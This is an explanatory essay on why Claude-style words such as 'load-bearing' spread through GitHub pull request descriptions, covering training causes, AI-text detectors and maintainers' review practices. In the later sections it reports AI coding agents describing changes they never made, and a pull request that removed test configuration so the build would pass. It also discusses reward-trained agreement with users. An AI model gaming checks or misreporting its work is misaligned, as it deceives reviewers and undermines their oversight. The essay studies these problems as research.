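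3c / (3c + x)

Here c is the chance that a Claude Code description lands in the group, and x is the same chance for Codex.

| Claude Code's chance (c) | Codex's chance (x) | Claude Code's share of the group |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 20% | 92% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 40% | 80% | 60% |

Claude Code would therefore account for most of these descriptions even if Codex's were twice as likely to fit the group. The three-to-one ratio is uncertain, though, because it counts only disclosed use, and Codex users may disclose less often. An agent's name also doesn't always identify the model. Cursor, for example, lets programmers choose models from several companies, including Anthropic.

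### The same words from other models

Several Hacker News readers had also seen this vocabulary from OpenAI's models. One had seen "load-bearing" and similar phrases from Codex. Another had noticed them becoming more common in conversations with OpenAI's models and with Claude at about the same time. A third found that GPT-5.6 Sol usually wrote well but drifted into Claude's style in long conversations.

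Other readers noticed differences between the models. One complained that Sol attached "unusually" to everything, and another said they had never seen Codex write anything as strange as the examples from Claude. These are only impressions, but they suggest that the models share some habits and not others.

Codex could also pick up Claude's words from the project it is working on. A language model tends to continue in the style of the text it is given. If Claude wrote a project's documentation and called every boundary a "seam", Codex may use the word when it describes a change to that project. The description would then contain Claude's vocabulary even though Codex wrote it.

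The same thing can happen during training, because companies sometimes train one model on the output of another (distillation). In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, cmart (2026) says that even mild distillation from Claude passes on its style, and gives Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as an example. GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 4 sound more normal to cmart. If cmart is right about Kimi, Abraham's title could be right about where the words came from but wrong about which model wrote some of the descriptions.

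The words could also spread more slowly, if people publish Claude's text and other companies later collect it from the web and train on it. Rivals' models should then start using the words later than Claude. The reader who saw the words arrive in both companies' models at about the same time took this as a sign that one company was probably not copying the other. A shared change in training methods would fit that observation better, but one person's memory of when a word became common isn't precise enough to settle the question.

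### "Seam" and "load-bearing" before Claude

In software, a "seam" is a place where a programmer can change what a program does without editing the code there. Michael Feathers used the word this way in his 2004 book *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*. For example, if the invoice program gets the current date from a replaceable function, a test can substitute one that always returns December 31 without changing the invoice code. Claude uses the word more loosely, for almost any boundary between two parts.

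The origin of "load-bearing" is less clear. Hacker News readers remembered it from system administrators, from the phrase "load-bearing bug" (a fault that other code relies on), and from LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. One reader had used it since 2010, while another had never heard it in programming before Claude's Opus models.

This history explains how a model could have learned the words, but not why their use suddenly increased when it did. Feathers's book had been available for more than twenty years, and any large model has probably been trained on plenty of LessWrong. The increase more likely comes from something companies do to a model after training it on books and websites.

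### Wording in Claude Code's instructions

Claude Code gives the model a long set of instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first request. Models often reuse words from their input, so a favourite word of the person who wrote the prompt could end up in thousands of pull requests.

The instructions do contain "load-bearing", according to CodeDocs Vault's *Prompts and Guardrails (verbatim)*, an unofficial copy. A passage on the notes that Claude Code keeps between sessions tells the model to record why a note matters, so that it can later judge whether the note is "still load-bearing". The instructions also contain "genuinely" and "blast radius", another phrase that readers associate with Claude. "Plainly", second on Abraham's list, appears too, but in a passage that only Anthropic's staff received. "Quietly", "survived" and "seam" do not appear in the copied passages.

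One Hacker News reader wrote a rule against "load-bearing" and asked Claude about it. Claude answered that the rule conflicted with its built-in instructions to flag anything load-bearing. This is weak evidence, because a model can be wrong about its own instructions. Another reader quoted a reply on issue #53454 from Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. The reply, which Claude seems to have drafted, said the Claude Code team could help by using the term less in the product's prompts. This is the closest thing to a statement from Anthropic on the word, but it concerns a possible fix and doesn't establish the cause.

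The dates are evidence against the prompt being the main cause. Jadhav writes that Claude Code's source code leaked in March 2026. If the copy of the prompt comes from that leak, it already contained "load-bearing" before Opus 4.7, when the model in use rarely wrote the term. A prompt given to both models can't by itself explain the difference between them. It could still have contributed if the newer model copied the wording of its instructions more readily.

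Anthropic then shortened the prompt, by 80% according to Willison's notes on the Claude Code team. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, dated July 24, it explained that earlier models had sometimes needed repeated instructions. The 45% figure covers July 21 to August 17, almost entirely after this announcement. If the deleted text included "load-bearing", the vocabulary stayed common without it.

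### What training rewards

After a model has learned to predict text, companies adjust it with rewards. In one common method, people compare two answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Jadhav uses this to explain "You're absolutely right!", a phrase from Claude Code that annoyed users in the summer of 2025. Anthropic had found in 2023 that people tended to prefer answers that agreed with them, and that a model trained on their choices learned to agree before checking. The explanation works less well for "load-bearing", because the word doesn't flatter the user.

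cmart doubts that human preferences are responsible. Writers have competed for readers for centuries, and the result doesn't sound like Claude. But a person who compares two answers sees each metaphor once or twice. "Load-bearing" may look clever the first time and become irritating by the hundredth, and a comparison of two answers can't measure that.

A very slight preference would be enough. The standard method balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, the odds of an answer with a certain word, relative to the same answer without it, change by this factor:

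exp(Δr / β)

Δr is the difference in reward between the two answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If people choose the answer with the word 55% of the time, the usual model of such choices gives Δr = ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. The word then becomes 7 times as likely if β is 0.1 and 55 times as likely if β is 0.05. Real training is messier, since it may stop early and the preference may not hold in every context. The calculation shows only that a slight preference for the word could be enough to produce a factor of 24.

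OpenAI has given a much more specific account of a similar habit. *Where the goblins came from* explains that OpenAI's models, starting with GPT-5.1, put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. While training "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, OpenAI had unintentionally given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them.

The numbers make the explanation convincing. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 (The Deep Feed, 2026). By GPT-5.4, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT traffic but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". For the same amount of traffic, the word was therefore about 78 times as common with the Nerdy personality as in the rest of ChatGPT.

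A third of the mentions still came from people who hadn't chosen the Nerdy personality. The Deep Feed attributes the spread to a feedback loop in which some answers that mentioned creatures became training examples for later models, and those models learned from them regardless of which personality the user had chosen.

Something similar could have happened with "load-bearing", another metaphor that suddenly became common between two versions of a model. OpenAI could test its explanation because it had the reward scores and could compare personalities. Only Anthropic can run the equivalent test for Claude, by scoring pairs of answers that differ only in that word and counting how often the word appears at successive stages of training. Outsiders can identify rewards as the most plausible cause, but they can't tell which reward was responsible.

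### Writing for other agents

Some Hacker News readers thought Claude had learned to write as if its reader were Claude. Claude Code can divide a job among several agents, and CodeDocs Vault's copy of its instructions tells each one to send back a concise report, which the main agent passes on to the user. The main agent has seen all the work but the user hasn't, so a summary that is clear to the agent can confuse the user. One programmer described notes between sessions that no person could follow but that a new Claude session understood easily.

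This would explain undefined terms and packed sentences better than it explains the frequent use of "quietly", and it may not be needed even for the first two. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, complains that Fable 5 and Opus 5 write bulleted lists disguised as paragraphs, and partly blames a system prompt that discouraged bullets without giving a reason. Comparing the reports Claude writes for other agents with its answers to people would help separate the explanations. If "load-bearing" is equally common in both, the intended reader probably doesn't explain it.

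A few people suspected that the vocabulary was a deliberate mark. cmart speculated, without much confidence, that someone at Anthropic wanted Claude's text to be recognisable. Others blamed the SynthID watermark, but Anthropic was still only planning to use it in Claude when Gruber wrote about it in late August, four months after issue #53454. A good watermark also favours different words in different contexts, because a word that always became more common would be easy to spot and remove.

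### Attempts to remove the words

Users first tried to forbid these words. Many added rules against "load-bearing" to CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads, but Jadhav reports that the word kept appearing. According to Willison's notes from the Claude Code team, many instructions of the form "don't do X" can make the latest models' results worse, so longer lists of forbidden words may also do harm.

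The script from joladev avoids this problem, but it changes only the messages on the programmer's screen. If Claude opens a pull request with "load-bearing" in the description, the word still goes to GitHub, and the programmer may never notice.

The companies have also used instructions to discourage certain words. Fable 5.1's system prompt instructed Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", on the grounds that they sound insincere. Breunig considers this a quick fix for a habit that Anthropic either couldn't train out or noticed too late. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that OpenAI's prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex twice instructed the model not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

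Retraining seems to work better, although new habits can replace the old ones. Anthropic said it had targeted excessive agreement in Sonnet 4.5, released on September 29, 2025. By the new year, users were complaining about other words. Jadhav notes that this doesn't prove the release ended the phrase "You're absolutely right!".

Opus 5.5, from September 2026, changed more measurably. The marketing agency Graphite compared articles by ten models and by people on 9,974 matched topics. Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that the difference between the models' word frequencies and people's fell by 19%, from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. Graphite still found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that were at least twice as common in Opus 5.5's articles as in people's.

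The fall in em dashes means that if someone continues Abraham's count on GitHub, the number could drop even if Claude writes as many descriptions as before. Graphite's overall figures can't show whether "load-bearing" became rarer in pull requests. They also predate Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November.

### The same code changes, described by several models

Researchers could settle the question by having several models describe the same code changes. They could take 500 changes from July and August 2026, remove the original descriptions, and give each model the code with the same short request. They would then assign each new description to the nearest of Abraham's eight August profiles. Using the same changes for every model would rule out subject matter as the cause of any difference between them. For each model, the margin of error on the share of descriptions assigned to a given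 profile would be at most about 4.4 percentage points.

Graphite's study is the closest existing example. It gave every model the same fixed prompt, which didn't ask for a human style or for the removal of known signs of AI. But it used articles, and a model that writes "quietly" in an essay about retail may not use the word in a pull request that fixes a bug.

The test should include the models that programmers were using at the time, among them Opus 4.7, Opus 5, the models in Codex and Kimi K3. Some of the 500 changes should come from projects without AI-written documentation, because Codex could pick up Claude's words from such documentation. If 80% of Claude's descriptions fell into the growing group and only 10% of the other models' did, the title would be largely justified. If the figure were about 80% for every model, the group would represent current AI writing in general, and Claude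 would stand out only because people use it so much.

Running Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with two versions of the instructions would also help identify the cause. The numbers here are hypothetical counts of "load-bearing" per 10,000 words.

| Model and instructions | If training is the cause | If Opus 4.7 copies its instructions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.6, word absent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opus 4.6, word present | 0.5 | 0.5 |
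| Opus 4.7, word absent | 12 | 0.5 |
| Opus 4.7, word present | 12 | 12 |

The test would show how each model writes under controlled conditions, but not how many pull requests it wrote. Estimating that would require combining the results with better usage figures in the formula. For example, if there were three Claude Code descriptions for every one from Codex, and each had an 80% and 30% chance respectively of falling in the group, Claude Code would have written 89% of the two agents' descriptions in the group.

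The switch from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 in the autumn may also provide a natural experiment. If Opus 5.5's descriptions fit the growing group much less often than Opus 5's in the test, the group's share on GitHub should have fallen as programmers switched. A fall at that time would be good evidence that Claude had been supplying the vocabulary, provided the August profiles were unchanged and there was no similar change in Codex.

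## Judging one pull request by its wording

Suppose a maintainer reads a new pull request description that calls the time-zone conversion "load-bearing". The word is some evidence that AI wrote the text. How strong that evidence is depends on things the description doesn't show, including how much AI text the project receives.

If the word were missing, the maintainer would learn almost nothing, because only about one description in 510 contains it. Even if AI wrote every description that contains the word, all in the last four weeks, and wrote half of all descriptions in that period, the word's absence would lower the chance of AI authorship only from 50% to about 48%.

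Finding "load-bearing" in a description is more informative than not finding it, but mainly about which vocabulary group the description belongs to. Nearly all uses of the term were in the growing group, but AI may have written anywhere from little more than half to almost all of that group, depending on how often descriptions written by people fall into it. A different random seed can also move a description out of the group.

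AI's share of the group also varies from project to project. Suppose the group includes 80% of AI-written descriptions and 5% of human-written ones in every project. In a project where AI writes 60% of all descriptions, it wrote 96% of those in the group. In a project where AI writes 5% of all descriptions, it wrote 46% of those in the group, so the maintainer would be wrong more often than not to assume that AI wrote them.

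The circumstances can matter more than any of these numbers. In a program for structural engineers, "load-bearing" may refer to an actual wall. A programmer who fixed the invoice filter by hand may have asked Claude to translate the description from Portuguese. If so, the maintainer would correctly detect AI wording in the description but wrongly infer that AI wrote the code.

### AI-text detectors on short, technical writing

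The maintainer could paste the description into an AI-text detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Detectors combine many features, so they don't depend on one rare word, but most do badly on texts this short.

In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 30 text features, such as the number of paragraphs and the variety of words. On essays, news and fiction like those in the training data, the detectors wrongly flagged 6% to 11% of human writing as AI-generated. On a broader collection that included scientific papers and peer reviews, the best detector wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts, or 74%.

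That detector still had an F1 of about 0.80, because the F1 formula leaves out the human texts that a detector labels correctly. AI had written 63% of the test texts, so a program that labelled every text as AI would have scored 0.77. A maintainer choosing a detector should therefore check its false positive rate, the proportion of human texts that it flags.

Short texts caused many of the mistakes. The most common length of a wrongly flagged human text was 34 words, and the median description in Abraham's corpus has 65. The detector had also learned to treat a single paragraph as a sign of AI. The human texts it wrongly flagged had a median of one paragraph, a normal length for a pull request description, compared with 17 for those it classified correctly. Pudasaini and colleagues found that it could also wrongly flag technical writing, because a restricted vocabulary can resemble AI's.

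Turnitin, which makes a widely used AI detector, suggests a minimum of 300 words. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin reported that below this length, its false positive rate differed significantly between native and non-native writers of English. This is a serious problem for a project with contributors from around the world, because many programmers write descriptions in English even when it isn't their first language.

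Mixed authorship causes further errors. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes research in which detectors performed poorly when people had edited AI-written sentences or when a text often switched between human and AI writing. A programmer who corrects an agent's draft before posting it produces this kind of mixed text.

A detector built for pull requests does better. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) used 33,580 pull requests by the five agents in the AIDev dataset and the 6,618 that AIDev lists as human. With tool names and automatic notes removed, the detector separated the two groups by their titles and descriptions with an F1 of 0.85, on equal numbers of each. On projects it had not seen during training, the F1 was 0.81. The code alone gave an F1 of only 0.65, so maintainers trying to tell whether an agent wrote a pull request have good reason to look at the wording.

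An F1 score of 0.81 on equal numbers of AI-written and human-written descriptions means roughly one mistake in five. Suppose AI wrote 20 of the 100 descriptions a project receives, and the program classifies 81% of each kind correctly. It would flag about 16 AI-written descriptions and 15 human-written ones, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong.

The true accuracy may be somewhat higher, because at least 5% of the supposedly human pull requests disclosed AI help, so some of the program's apparent mistakes were probably correct. But the data ends in July 2025, long before the vocabulary in Abraham's growing group became common. Claude Code was also the hardest agent to tell from the others. Without Claude Code's automatic notes, the program identified that agent's pull requests with an F1 of 0.45, compared with 0.98 for Codex.

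*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports 97.2% for telling five agents apart, but only on pull requests already known to have been opened by an agent. Ghaleb recommends using flags that suggest an unfamiliar agent to send pull requests for review, not to decide authorship.

### Agents' descriptions and reviewers' responses

The available studies suggest that clear mismatches between agent-written descriptions and the code are uncommon, so knowing that an agent wrote a description probably does little to help a maintainer decide whether to accept the change.

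*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from the same five agents. Claude Code and Copilot wrote long descriptions, and Claude Code tended to add emojis. Cursor wrote mostly plain text with more polite phrases. Codex used the most headings and lists relative to length, partly because its descriptions are short. One heading in a 250-character text counts as four per 1,000 characters.

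In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored how well the descriptions of 23,247 closed pull requests from the same dataset matched the code. They compared each description's length with the size of the change, the kinds of file it mentioned with the kinds that had changed, and its language with the type of task, then combined the results into one score. By this measure, 406 descriptions, or 1.7%, clearly didn't match the code.

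The researchers tested the score on 600 pull requests that two of them labelled by hand. It detected only 55% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were false alarms. If those rates held for the whole dataset, the true figure would be about 2.4%.

| Agent | Merged | Median time until merged or closed | Clear mismatch between description and code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
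| Codex | 82.6% | 0.02 hours | 0.8% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 0.90 hours | 4.5% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 1.95 hours | 0.9% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 8.91 hours | 0.4% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 13.0 hours | 8.7% |

The first two columns come from Watanabe and colleagues, and the last from Gong and colleagues. Devin had the lowest rate of mismatches but the second-lowest merge rate, so an accurate description isn't enough to get a change accepted. Codex's high merge rate is not good evidence that headings and lists help, because its median pull request was merged or closed about a minute after it was opened, too soon for anyone to have read much. Many programmers were probably merging their own agents' work.

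Reviewers' comments are an unreliable guide to whether a pull request will be merged. Cursor received the largest share of negative comments but had the second-highest merge rate. Only 22% of the pull requests received any reviewer feedback, and Watanabe and colleagues caution that the differences between agents may come from the tasks or projects rather than the descriptions.

Gong and colleagues classified by hand 432 descriptions that partly or completely failed to match the code. The most common fault, found in 45.4%, was describing changes that the agent hadn't made. An agent might report a new test for the invoice filter when the code contains none. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% had generic or unfinished text.

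Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the clearly mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others, but much of that difference comes from Copilot. Of the 406 mismatches, Copilot produced 234, and reviewers accepted only eight of its 234. Some may have been jobs that Copilot started and never finished. For the other four agents together, reviewers accepted about 62% of the mismatched pull requests and 82% of the rest, so a mismatch is still a bad sign, but a weaker one than the overall figures suggest.

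People's descriptions can also fail to match their code. Ogenrwot and Businge's count of shared words gave similar results for agents and people. They also used a language model trained on code to compare meaning, and found that the average similarity between description and code was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people, out of a maximum of 1. This is reassuring about agents, but the study included only merged pull requests, so it left out some of the worst ones, which reviewers had already rejected.

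### The dispute over the prose

A description can match the code and still be tiring to read. Varda and Boykis had already complained about AI-written descriptions, and some readers of Abraham's page also found AI-written prose hard to follow. One described AI-written plans that looked thorough at a glance but made no sense. Another thought the roundabout sentences and odd word choices usually had a coherent point behind them.

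Other readers preferred the new prose, including the one who thought the average description had barely been English before. The disagreement is partly about what AI's text replaced. Here is an invented description of the invoice fix, as a hurried programmer might have written it:

> fix tz bug

And here is another, in the style of the growing group:

> The time-zone conversion is load-bearing here. The filter quietly relied on server time, so late invoices survived into the following day. This makes the seam explicit and adds a test that fails without it.

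The longer version takes more effort to read than "fix tz bug", but it is better because it tells a reviewer what caused the fault and that there is a test. A careful programmer would have given the same facts in plainer words, saying that the filter ignored the user's time zone and put late invoices under the wrong date. The longer style is a loss for a team that used to write descriptions like that, though it probably helps a project where most descriptions were left blank.

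None of the studies above measured how well reviewers understood what they read. Researchers could test this by planting a few faults in a code change and giving the same change to several groups of reviewers, each with a different description. Comparing how many faults each group found, and how long each took, would show whether the extra prose helps.

### How projects filter contributions

Some maintainers already reject pull requests as "slop", a common term for low-quality AI work. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular, established projects for pull requests that maintainers had renamed or labelled with such terms. They found 1,786 from 76 projects, opened between July 2024 and July 2026. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. Only 11 of the 1,786 were merged, and the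 median time to rejection was about six hours.

The number is a minimum, because other projects may use different labels or close such pull requests without one. The high rejection rate does not confirm that AI wrote them, since maintainers applied nearly all the labels and also made most of the decisions. Some authors may have been inexperienced people working without AI. Only 4.1% of authors objected, but newcomers may leave rather than argue.

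The researchers also recorded why maintainers, or bots acting for them, had flagged or closed each pull request. Some had more than one reason. These are the most common, along with a few others that are easy to check:

| Reason | Maintainers | Bots |
|---|---:|---:|
| None given | 439 | – |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | – |
| Changes made no sense | 122 | – |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 54 |
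| Seemed pointless | 92 | – |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 79 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 12 |
| Duplicated another pull request | 76 | – |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 10 |
| Didn't fix the problem | 64 | – |
| Changes inconsistent with each other or the description | 49 | – |
| Failed to build | 42 | – |

"Looked AI-generated" is the reason for closing a pull request that comes closest to judging by wording, and maintainers gave it less often than reasons about the change itself. It may also explain some of the 439 closures without a stated reason. Most of those came from two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click, which together supplied about 42% of the sample. Raskin and colleagues suggest that tired maintainers may have stopped explaining their decisions.

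GitHub's own measures limit the number of pull requests without judging their text. In February, GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) described settings that let a project accept pull requests only from its collaborators or turn them off entirely. A milder option, added on June 17 and explained in *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026), lets maintainers cap how many pull requests an outside contributor has open in a project at once. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Since August 6, an organisation can set one limit for all its projects, according to *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

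Pull requests that an agent opens count towards the user's limit, so with a limit of two, a programmer whose agent can produce ten fixes in an afternoon has to choose two to submit. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes Nicholas Tindle of the AutoGPT project, who says the feature has "helped us want to review pull requests again". The limit can't stop someone from opening one pull request in each of several hundred projects. GitHub says it is still exploring that problem.

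A cap also treats a careful newcomer and a careless one alike. GitHub planned to exempt people automatically if they had an older account or a previously merged pull request. Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article, reports that both exemptions arrived on October 28 and argues that judging contributions by their sender puts newcomers at a disadvantage. The disadvantage here is modest, because a new contributor can still submit work up to the limit.

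Some projects have gone further. The analyst firm RedMonk reports that Ghostty, a terminal program, permanently bans people who submit bad AI-generated code, and that the drawing tool tldraw decided to close all outside pull requests automatically. A mistaken guess about authorship does much more harm when it leads to a permanent ban than when it leads to a cap.

Disclosure rules let maintainers ask contributors whether they used AI instead of guessing from the wording. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined about 280 AI policies in popular open-source projects. Of these, 48.8% require contributors to disclose AI use, 4.6% say that disclosure isn't required, and the rest give no guidance on disclosure. The search engine Meilisearch requires people to disclose any use of generative AI, while the Python project appreciates disclosure but doesn't require it.

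Contributors often don't say that they used AI. They disclosed it at the start in only 13.9% of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied, and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. These figures may understate how often people disclose AI use in general, because some of the projects may not have required disclosure and maintainers may be less likely to flag someone who has been open about it.

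A few projects do have rules about who writes the text of a pull request. One of the study's examples is typescript-eslint, a code-checking tool whose maintainers accept AI-generated code but want a person to write the description. A maintainer there who sees "load-bearing" has a fair reason to ask the contributor about it, but the word alone would be poor grounds for rejecting the work.

### Checks that need no guess about authorship

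A maintainer can start by checking whether the code builds and passes the project's automatic tests, and whether the pull request changes how those tests run. Raskin and colleagues found one pull request that had removed the configuration for automatic testing to make the build pass.

Next, the maintainer can search the project's open pull requests and issues to see whether somebody else has already fixed the fault, is working on it, or is still discussing what the fix should be. This takes a minute or two and can save the maintainer from reading the code.

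Gong and colleagues suggest some quick ways to spot a description that doesn't match its code. The reviewer can check that the pull request contains changes, that the description isn't too brief for the amount of code, and that no markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) are left over. None of these checks will catch a plausible claim about a test that doesn't exist, so the reviewer still has to compare the main claims with the files.

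For a bug fix, running the new test on the old code is a stronger check. If the invoice test also passes without the fix, it doesn't test the fault. Some projects ask contributors to provide evidence themselves. Refined GitHub, a browser extension, has a bot that asks for a screenshot or video showing that the author tried the change.

One reader of Abraham's page objected that "load-bearing" is a strange way to say "required" when the writer can't explain what requires the thing. The maintainer can also ask what would break without the time-zone conversion. The contributor may get the answer from an agent, but the maintainer can check it by removing the conversion and running the tests.
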